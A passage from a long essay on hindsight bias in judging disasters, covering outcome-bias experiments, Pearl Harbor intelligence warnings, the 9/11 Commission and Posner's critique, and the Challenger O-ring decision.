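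A hearing about what to do also differs from a trial about whom to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that both groups had to apply the same 10% threshold, and that a real defendant faces a trial in any case. This is a good legal answer, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from knowing about the flood and how much from the courtroom. The students also reached their verdicts alone, without a jury's discussion, and the judge did not tell them that the plaintiff had to prove the case.

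The experiment also doesn't show which group judged the risk more accurately, since an invented river has no true probability of flooding. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized, which they call a foresight bias. If so, the people at the trial may have judged the risk more accurately. Their verdict would still be unfair to the city under a rule that judges it by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

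### Whether one flood could justify the change

Anyone who sees a flood in a bridge's first winter should think floods more likely than before. How much more depends on the amount of evidence behind the earlier estimate. Suppose a juror's estimate was 5% and was worth 20 years of evidence, as if the juror had watched the bridge for 20 winters and seen one flood. The next winter brings another flood. The juror has now seen two floods in 21 winters:

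(1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) = 9.5%

This is still below 10%, so the juror should say the operator is not worth hiring, even for next winter. If the 5% rested on less evidence, one flood would raise it more.

| Years of evidence behind an estimate of 5% | Estimate after one flood |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 6.6% |

A juror's first estimate of 5% would rise above 10% only if it counted for less than 18 years of evidence. For it to rise to 15%, which like 5% was one of the most common answers, it would have to count for only eight and a half years.

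The meteorologist's record covered 60 years, and the river was dangerously high in five of them. If the bridge would have caused a flood in each of those five years, the yearly chance would be 5 in 60, or 8.3%. Adding the year of the flood makes it 6 in 61, or 9.8%. That is probably too high, because a flood also needed something to block the river. But nobody had seen this bridge in winter before, and ice might dam the river even in an ordinary year. A juror who gave the record little weight for these reasons could have put the chance above 10% without any error of reasoning. The calculation makes it unlikely that most of the gap between the groups was justified, but it doesn't show that any particular juror reasoned badly.

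The calculation also favors the jurors, because it counts the later flood as an extra year of data. The judge told them to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now", so the flood should not count that way. At most it could help a juror who was unsure how to interpret the old testimony, which is the kind of inference Hedden defends.

### When the judges know the risk

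The students at the bridge trial could say that the flood had taught them something about the river, but Baron and Hershey's participants already knew that 8% of patients died from the bypass operation, so they could not justify their ratings by saying that the outcome had taught them about the risk. The original 20 students rated both the successful and the fatal version, and some said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In the 2023 replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each of the 692 participants saw only one version.

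On a scale from 3 to −3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are large, but they come from a single story. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether the failure lowered the ratings or the success raised them. Even after a failure, the average rating was on the "correct" side of the scale, so on the whole participants did not think the decision was wrong.

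Baron and Hershey's evidence that such ratings break people's own rule came from only eight participants. In the replication's much larger sample, nearly everyone thought that the outcome should count, and only 44 people said that it should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The estimated effect was d = 0.64, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Some participants may have taken "the outcome" to mean the risks that the patient had to weigh beforehand. If they understood the question as intended, though, most people believe in judging decisions partly by their outcomes, and reminding them that the outcome should not count may not change their judgment.

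These participants were laypeople reading a few sentences. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, tested experts on more realistic material. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the injury, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent injuries temporary. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study. The proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. The worse injury led to significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

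This experiment is probably the most useful for assessing inquiries, because hospitals and courts rely on reviewers like these. But all the patients suffered some harm, so it compares only worse injuries with milder ones. A reviewer might also defend a harsher rating by arguing that a permanent injury may be a sign of something missing from the notes, such as a longer delay before anyone noticed the problem. That could justify some difference, but it seems a weak reason for nearly a third of the ratings to change.

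### The average over many studies

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies of hindsight bias and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. The two results are not independent, since the later analysis could include many of the same studies. At a d of 0.39, the average person who knew the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who didn't. The effect is modest, and most answers from the two groups would fall in the same range.

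The true average may be lower, because journals have tended to prefer positive results. The average also combines results from very different tasks, such as guessing the answers to general knowledge questions and predicting how a patient will fare. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real settings. But it covers studies he especially likes, so it can't show how often people looked for the bias and failed to find it.

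The Brazilian result is a reason to doubt any fixed number for the size of hindsight bias, but not to doubt that the bias exists, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on Fischhoff's original passages. Someone who halves the odds in an inquiry's estimate to correct for the bias is relying on an average from a few classroom exercises, and the right correction in a given case might be zero or much larger.

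Legal research has produced similar findings, although much of it uses students or mock jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry, in which students and adults called for jury service considered a suit accusing police officers of an illegal search. Both groups had more sympathy for the plaintiff when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence, although what a search finds has no bearing on whether it was legal. In their review *Hindsight Bias and Law*, Giroux and colleagues (2016) treat the bias as a problem in both civil and criminal cases.

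The evidence on whether professional judges resist hindsight bias is mixed. Oeberst and Goeckenjan's *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice* (2016) found the bias in German judges' assessments of negligence. However, in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked about 900 American judges to decide cases on whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search, and the judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had turned up. This may be because the law on searches is detailed, and judges learn from experience that they must disregard what the police found. The test for negligence is only what a reasonable person would have done, which leaves more room for the outcome to influence the answer. If that is the reason, accident inquiries should resemble negligence cases in this respect, since they seldom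 have detailed rules about what people should have foreseen.

Little research covers some of the other experts courts rely on. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review that found only 23 studies in two decades on biases in areas such as forensic risk assessment.

### From a half-hour recording to a long inquiry

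Hindsight bias shows up in students after a few minutes, whereas a disaster inquiry may last for months and employ specialists who can ask for more evidence. The extra time and expertise will sometimes help, but they can't be assumed to remove the bias. Fischhoff's participants could not check their impression of what others had thought, but an investigator may have a written risk estimate or a dated warning, such as the NTSB's 1972 letter about the DC-10.

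The experiments may underestimate the problem because investigators also choose which evidence to collect. Fischhoff's groups all read the same passage, so the outcome could change only how much importance they gave to each fact. An investigator who knows that a fuel tank overflowed will ask for everything about its gauge and may never open the files on a hundred other faults the same managers were dealing with. Even someone who later weighs the collected evidence fairly will overestimate how prominent the gauge was.

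Looking for causes may also strengthen the bias. Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991), in *Hindsight and Causality*, found no hindsight bias when a passage like Fischhoff's attributed the outcome to a chance event. Others read a version that attributed the victory to the discipline of the winning side's troops, and they showed as much bias as people who read only the outcome. Inquiries exist to explain disasters by causes other than chance, and even a correct explanation of this kind can make a disaster look more predictable than it was.

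Investigators also learn more than the outcome. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues in which people estimated the populations of countries and later tried to recall their estimates. Their memories shifted toward the true figures even when they had learned only the populations of *other* countries. They also became better at estimating populations they had not seen before. This suggests that hindsight bias can be a side effect of learning. After months of reading about cargo doors, an investigator understands them far better than most people did before the accident, and may find it hard to remember what it was like not to understand them.

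The closest thing to a test on long documents with many authors is a study of Wikipedia. In *Biases in the Production and Reception of Collective Knowledge*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2018) compared versions of articles from before and after various events. Most articles showed no sign of hindsight bias, but those about disasters did. People who knew nothing about an event became biased after reading a biased article about it. Wikipedia's editors have to cite reliable sources, as inquiries do, but they don't question witnesses or give the people they criticize a chance to reply. Good inquiries do both, so they may be less biased than the articles. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that having many authors and requiring sources is enough to prevent hindsight bias.

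Nobody has given two full inquiries the same files and told one of them that nothing happened, so we have to guess how far the laboratory figures apply. Disasters are much rarer than the outcomes Fischhoff used, the least likely of which had an average foresight probability of 6.3%. He found that learning an outcome tended to multiply its odds by more when it had seemed less likely, and the largest multiple was 3.5. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 would raise a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. An error of that size could lead an inquiry to condemn an owner who reasonably declined a precaution costing a five-hundredth of the loss from a disaster. The same error would make no difference to a precaution costing a hundred-thousandth of the loss, which would be worth buying at either probability.

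## Pearl Harbor and the number of warnings that came to nothing

The participants in Fischhoff's experiments read one passage about one war, but officials who have to foresee a disaster receive reports about many possible disasters, most of which never happen. The best-known study of their problem concerns the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet's base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. At 7:55 a.m. on December 7, 1941, more than 300 aircraft from six carriers attacked the island. According to *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), the report of a joint congressional committee, American forces suffered 3,435 casualties in less than two hours. The attackers also destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships.

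By the time of the attack, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, in a program called Magic. Once this became public, many people found it hard to believe that the attack had been a surprise. Some writers accused President Roosevelt of knowing about it in advance and letting it happen in order to bring the country into the war.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave a less sinister explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She argued that officials had plenty of signals, meaning warnings that pointed to the coming attack, but far more noise, meaning other warnings and reports. In her account, they could tell the two apart only after the attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to the book, called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary" blunder, though he wrote that it would be reassuring to think of it as an extraordinary one. The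 foreword is excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

### What else the warnings could have meant

The earliest famous warning came on January 27, 1941, when Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a rumor from a Peruvian diplomat that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in case of trouble with the United States. *Index of Exhibits*, a list in the online archive ibiblio, shows that the Chief of Naval Operations informed the Pacific Fleet on February 1. He added that naval intelligence did not believe the rumor. The Japanese navy had only just begun to consider such an attack, so the rumor may have been a lucky guess, one of many rumors a diplomat in Tokyo would have heard that year.

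In late September, Japan's foreign ministry asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Americans later called this the "bomb plot" message, because a bomber crew would want that information. But Japanese consuls routinely reported on ships. The intercepts in ibiblio's *Washington v Tokyo* include several such reports from Honolulu in January 1941. In September, a consul in Panama reported two warships leaving for the Pacific, and other consuls, in messages reproduced on the TimeGhost forum, reported a cruiser refueling at Manila and a British battleship under repair near San Francisco. The consul in Hollywood reported a cargo of aviation gasoline bound for Vladivostok, according to an official history of Magic reposted online in 2009. An officer in Washington who read these messages every week could have seen the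 five areas as a way to shorten the consul's telegrams or to help saboteurs.

Still, the grid was unusual. Most of the other reports concerned ships arriving and leaving, while a ship's exact position inside a harbor matters mainly to someone who plans to attack it there. Edwin Dorn, a senior Defense Department official, noted in his 1995 review, *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short*, that Washington never told the commanders in Hawaii about these instructions, though knowing of them might have led the commanders to see Hawaii as a likely target. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, insisted afterwards that he would have known an attack was coming if he had been given the intelligence held in Washington, and he listed what he would have done. The historian Louis Morton, quoted in *Certain Aspects of "Magic"*, a study in the archives of the National Security Agency, wondered how far hindsight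 had influenced that list.

Other intercepts indicated when something would happen but not where. Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington a deadline in late November, and in early December it told embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. These messages made war look close. Washington had already sent Kimmel a "war warning" on November 27, but it named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The History News Network article *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts further reports that suggested Siberia or the Panama Canal.

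Some of this competing material was accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor, so the officers who expected a move to the south were right. But they wrongly assumed that an attack there made one on Hawaii less likely. The word "noise" can therefore mislead, since the same report may be noise for someone defending Hawaii and an accurate warning for someone defending Manila.

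Radio silence was also ambiguous. The Navy's Hewitt Inquiry, in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, found that Kimmel received radio intelligence about the Japanese fleet every day. By the start of December his analysts had lost track of the carriers because they could not hear them transmitting. The carriers had also gone quiet in July, when Japan moved into southern Indochina, and had stayed in home waters, so the analysts guessed that they were there again. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a probability model to the case and concluded that the silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. That may be right, but the researchers already knew where the carriers had been when they chose to model the silence and set the probabilities.

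On the morning of the raid, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbor entrance. Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote in a report, reproduced in US congressional hearings, that the Navy had recently received quite a few similar reports. Admiral Bloch, who commanded the naval district, considered whether an attack was starting but dismissed the idea because of those earlier reports. Soon afterwards, an Army radar station detected the approaching aircraft, and the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

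No one had all these items at once. *Uncertain Oracle*, an Army intelligence history, describes them as scattered among agencies or delayed in the bureaucracy, with no central office to put them together. Today anyone can read them on one page, without the hundreds of consular reports that came between them.

### An invented example with 1,000 warnings

Nobody has counted the warnings that American officials received in 1941, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that an agency receives 1,000 warnings in a year and one of them is real. Its reviewers are good: they flag 90% of real warnings and only 5% of false ones. On average they will flag

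0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 999 = 0.90 + 49.95 ≈ 51 warnings

The chance that a flagged warning is real is 0.90 ÷ 50.85, or about 1.8%. The reviewers do badly because the base rate is only 1 in 1,000. The base rate is how often something occurs in the whole relevant class, including the cases that ended without harm. For half the flagged warnings to be real, the reviewers would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 of the false ones.

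Now suppose the attack happens. An inquiry starts from the one real warning and traces it through the files. Nine times out of ten, it will find that the agency's own reviewers had flagged the warning and that nobody acted on it. This finding would be true and sound damning, but the official who received the warning also had about 50 other flagged warnings, which the inquiry has no reason to look up.

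The official in this example may still have been wrong to do nothing. A 1.8% chance is about 18 times the base rate, and it justifies considerable effort if the potential loss is large enough. If the attack would cost $1 billion, the Hand formula justifies spending up to about $17.7 million on each flagged warning, as long as the spending would prevent the attack. Checking further may cost much less. If a second team, working independently and just as accurately, reviewed the 51 flagged warnings, it would flag only three or four of them again, and each of those would have about a 24% chance of being real.

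However, the second team needs different information, because two teams reading the same telegrams with the same assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes. Some reforms that seem to improve warning add to the noise. One lesson the joint committee drew from Pearl Harbor was that officials should always pass information to an outpost when in doubt. That rule would have brought Kimmel the bomb plot message, but it might also have brought him the telegram about the cruiser refueling at Manila and a great many like it.

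### Whether the decisive information was ever there

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that no intelligence available to American officials before the attack revealed a plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so even perfect analysts could not have found one. He rejected the idea that the evidence was lost in noise and blamed the failure on intelligence collection. The United States had no spies high in the Japanese navy, did not regularly photograph Japanese navy ships from the air, and could not read the navy's main code in time.

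A 1946 intelligence study held by the CIA supports part of Kahn's claim. Most Magic messages were diplomatic and mainly of interest to the State Department. Japan's diplomats did not need to know what the carriers were doing, so reading their telegrams would not reveal it. But the joint committee listed some important messages that translators finished only after the attack. In one, sent on December 6, the Honolulu consulate suggested there was still a good opportunity for a surprise attack. Kahn's claim is therefore safest if limited to what Americans had read by the morning of December 7, although the December 6 message gave only the consulate's opinion and not a plan.

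Six months after Pearl Harbor, US intelligence collection was much better. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how Navy codebreakers in Hawaii, led by Joseph Rochefort, broke into the Japanese naval code JN-25 and learned that Japan's next major target was Midway Island. US aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle there.

Erik Dahl uses the same contrast in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compares intelligence failures with successes. He thinks general warnings were common before most surprise attacks and did little good. Defenders succeeded when they had precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. Tactical warning, according to Small Wars Journal, concerns a specific incident, target or attacker, while strategic warning concerns broader dangers, such as the likelihood of war with Japan.

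Reviewers disagree about which of Dahl's two conditions was missing in Hawaii. One reviewer, published by Air University Press, reports that Dahl blames both a lack of tactical intelligence and leaders' poor response to the intelligence they had. Another, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, understood him to say that the information was available and presented before both battles, and that the main difference was that Admiral Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, listened. Both accounts can be partly right, since someone can receive a general warning of a carrier raid without learning its date.

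A leader's willingness to listen to warnings is hard to judge fairly after the event. Nimitz had a more precise warning than Kimmel, and he also knew what Japanese carriers had done at Pearl Harbor, which helped make him ready to believe in another attack. Historians seldom praise leaders who were just as receptive to warnings that turned out to be false.

These arguments have different implications for the claim that the attack was preventable. If Wohlstetter is right, the warning reached officials but did not stand out, and the remedy was better analysis or better sharing of information. If Kahn is right, no warning of this particular attack reached anyone who could act, and more analysts would not have helped. The missing precaution would then be years of spending on spies and codebreakers, which someone would have had to justify in the 1930s. Dahl's argument leaves more room for blame,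 because commanders could still be faulted for neglecting precautions that required only a general sense of danger, though not those that required a date and a target.

The commanders had that general sense of danger. In a letter of February 7, 1941, reproduced in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that the real dangers were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. In a joint estimate that year, the Army and Navy ranked air attack first among the threats to Hawaii. But Marshall testified in 1944 that, as far as he could recall, he and his colleagues had not anticipated an attack there. Fischhoff and Beyth's participants tended to remember having expected what happened. Marshall seems to have made the opposite error, or else he no longer expected an attack by December.

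Kimmel had too few patrol planes to search the ocean far from Oahu in every direction for long, and constant flying would have worn out aircraft and crews that he expected to need in a war. Because he didn't know when an attack might come, it is hard to blame him for not searching all year, though a limited search after November 27 was more reasonable to expect. Longer radar coverage would have taken far fewer resources. The Army normally ran its mobile sets only from 4 to 7 a.m., and the operators who saw the attackers just after 7 had stayed on for practice. Even without knowing Japan's plans, the Army could have run the sets longer and staffed a center able to tell friendly aircraft from others. These steps would not have stopped the attack, but even half an hour's warning could have put crews at their guns and some fighters in the air.

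### The 9/11 Commission and Richard Posner

The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 tried to avoid hindsight bias. Its 2004 report has a chapter on foresight and hindsight, which quotes Wohlstetter on how clear a signal becomes after the event. The commissioners wrote that knowing what happened makes the path to it stand out and everything else harder to see. They said that before judging anyone, they had asked whether what now seemed obvious would have meant much at the time.

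The 9/11 commissioners still found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management. Part of their case relied on a standard that existed before the attacks. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for warning of surprise attack, which involved imagining how an enemy might strike, working out what signs the preparations would leave, and looking for those signs. The commissioners concluded that the agencies had not really tried these methods against terrorists using aircraft as weapons. This criticism is stronger than a list of missed clues because someone could have made it in 2000. But it doesn't show that the methods would have worked, or how many other kinds of attack the analysts would have had to study as well.

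Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made roughly that objection in a 2004 review for the *New York Times*. He admired the commission's narrative but thought its conclusions did not follow from it. He argued that hindsight makes it easy to find missed opportunities and tempting to infer that the system was defective, when the narrative was also consistent with bad luck, a skillful enemy and the difficulty of protecting an almost unlimited number of targets. He doubted that a government could survey every possible disaster and act to prevent each one. He also opposed the commission's plan to centralize intelligence, partly because separate agencies bring different points of view.

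Posner's criticism is strongest against the reorganization. A few missed chances can't show that one structure is worse than another unless someone also examines the plots that the old structure stopped. His criticism is weaker against particular safeguards. Hijackers had been seizing airliners for decades, so an airline could see the use of a stronger cockpit door without imagining a suicide attack. Dahl also disputes some of the commission's findings, but he thinks the attacks again show the need for precise intelligence and for leaders who act on it.

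### The cost of acting on every warning

In a 2007 essay, *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued that people looking back greatly underestimate the cost of effective precautions. They count only the cost of fixing the one fault that caused the disaster, like the single guard in the example of the 250 machines. Preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that seemed equally severe. He applied this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers had accepted many hazards besides the one that destroyed it.

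He made the same point about September 11. Officials probably had minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot, he wrote, but also of mafia activity and nuclear material for sale. Afterwards the FAA banned box-cutters from aircraft, as if failing to ban them had been the whole problem. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that the people responsible for preventing terrorism had worried about something much like what happened, and their superiors had ignored them. The reply was to ask which fifty other things they had worried about.

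Anyone who calls a disaster preventable should be able to say how many other dangers looked equally severe beforehand. The number might be as small as three, and acting on all of them may then have been feasible. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a destroyer in 2000, so by 2001 a warning about it was not far-fetched. Blum and Paté-Cornell add that an unlikely attack can still deserve attention if its consequences would be bad enough. "Equally severe" should therefore cover both how likely a danger seems and how much harm it could do.

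Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the cost of responding to warnings, and it is most persuasive when every response is expensive. Acting on a warning may mean grounding a fleet, or only making a phone call or running a radar set for a few more hours. In the invented example, responding to all 51 flagged warnings at $100,000 each would cost about $5 million, far less than a $1 billion loss.

Some precautions, moreover, protect against many dangers at once. Suppose a government faces 50 dangers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss from each is $10 million a year. If removing one danger costs $15 million a year, no single remedy is worth buying, and Yudkowsky's conclusion holds. Now suppose that a general measure, such as a better emergency service, costs $60 million a year and halves the expected loss from 20 of the dangers. It saves

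20 × 0.5 × $10 million = $100 million a year

and is clearly worth buying. The Hand formula can handle this if one adds up the savings over every hazard that the precaution reduces:

B < r₁P₁L₁ + r₂P₂L₂ + …

where r is the fraction of the expected loss from each hazard that the precaution removes.

An inquiry that considers only the disaster that happened can therefore make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes. The general measure saves only $5 million a year on any one of the 20 dangers, so an inquiry that compared the measure's whole cost with that saving would wrongly excuse the government for not buying it. Inquiries into a single disaster are also likely to miss general measures, because they look for whatever would have stopped that disaster most directly.

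General precautions can't always replace specific ones, because protecting against one danger sometimes increases another. After the warning of November 27, Short prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could guard them, which made them easier to destroy from the air. A reinforced cockpit door keeps out a hijacker whatever weapon he carries, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before flying an airliner into a mountain. No commander can literally follow the joint committee's advice after Pearl Harbor to prepare for "any eventuality", but he can ask which measures would help against most of the attacks he might face. Short could have asked that in November 1941 without knowing which attack was coming.

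## Challenger and Columbia: what engineers knew before each flight

The warnings about Pearl Harbor were scattered among offices that did not share them, but engineers at one company had most of the evidence before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost on January 28, 1986. The night before the launch, they argued about it by telephone with NASA, the US space agency. Hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, headed by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, with the physicist Richard Feynman among its members.

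### The joint and its record

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Workers at the launch site assembled each booster from steel segments. At each "field joint", the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to tighten the joint and did not expect hot gas ever to touch the rubber.

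According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), a 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open rather than closed, by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1979 he drafted a memo warning that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal completely. The commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy.

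Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, eroding a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system. In the summer of 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. That December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such parts, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, told the commission that people had thought the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Several managers continued to believe that the backup ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly.

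Damage to the rings became more common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. Engineers also had a plausible explanation for the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. From February 1984 they tested all field joints at 200 pounds per square inch, up from 50 or 100. Before that change, hot gas had affected the field joints on one of the eight flights whose boosters engineers could inspect, compared with six of the next 15.

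The first sign that cold mattered came in January 1985, when a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints and left black soot. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, took an 18-page analysis to a review at his own center. Headquarters got a one-page version that did not mention temperature.

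Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In June they took apart a different joint, at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April, and found that its primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy responded with a "launch constraint", which required managers to deal with the problem before each flight, and then waived it for six consecutive flights. He reasoned that a weak leak test had let a bad seal through and that testing at 200 pounds would catch the next one.

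On July 31, 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that people could die. The copy at the Online Ethics Center is addressed to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, and lists no recipient at NASA. But on August 19 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of damage. They called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force the next day. By October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, had written a memorandum that began "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He later testified that he had wanted to ship no more motors until someone fixed the joint, but had said so "not to the right people".

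### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F at the planned launch time. The Rogers Commission used participants' testimony to reconstruct what happened next. At 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their charts by telephone to Marshall and to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be harder and slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Lund then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

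Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on an October flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on the cold flight had been blacker and more extensive. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

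Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. They argued that the primary ring would still seal after losing three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far, and that the backup ring was in position to seal if the primary failed. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor. Nobody at Marshall or Kennedy could hear this discussion. When a Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody answered.

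Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that the night before the launch it had tried to prove that the booster would not work. Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on *Challenger*. They could honestly have given only a probability of failure, and nobody had calculated one.

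By the morning, the people involved had very different information:

| Person | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson, Thiokol engineers | The damage record, the rubber tests, the soot | An estimate of the risk |
| Lund, Thiokol vice president | The same, and Boisjoly's July memorandum | An estimate of the risk |
| Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz, Marshall managers | The damage record, the charts, the first recommendation | An account of what the engineers had said in private |
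| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Word that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it | The strength of the engineers' opposition |
| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the officials above Marshall in the launch decision | Brief references to O-ring damage in earlier reviews | The launch constraint and Thiokol's objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz did know of one dissenter. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich shortly before midnight about the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his level.

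The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known everything. Several of those officials said the same, but only after the accident, and their statements are no more reliable than Admiral Kimmel's list of what he would have done with better intelligence. The managers at Marshall had seen the charts and still favored launching.

### The commission's verdict and Vaughan's

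The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat damage to the rings as unavoidable and acceptable, and that the August briefing alone contained enough information to require a repair before the next flight. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to please a major customer. Feynman described the pattern as "a kind of Russian roulette" in which the shuttle flew with damaged rings, nothing happened, and people decided that the next flight must be safer than they had thought. The successful flights were only weak evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of completing 24 flights without one (0.95²⁴).

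After ten years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular account that managers under pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the warnings looked mixed when they arrived because undamaged flights followed damaged ones, weak because each incident seemed to have its own explanation, or routine because damage had become common. The people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed them to accept a risk if they could justify it with an engineering analysis.

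The flight record supports her on several points. The six flights after the cold flight of January 1985 had no damage in their field joints. We can now see that all six flew at 67°F or above, but at the time they looked like good news. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Hardy said the teleconference was much like many earlier discussions about whether a shuttle was ready.

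Vaughan called the process "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA volume, explains that people gradually came to regard something anomalous as normal, and gives the O-rings' behavior as the main example. The engineers at first expected no erosion, then allowed up to 0.090 inches, and had a reason for each change. A group can do this without any member thinking that anyone has broken a rule. Vaughan also emphasized that NASA dispersed knowledge among separate groups, so few people could see the whole trend.

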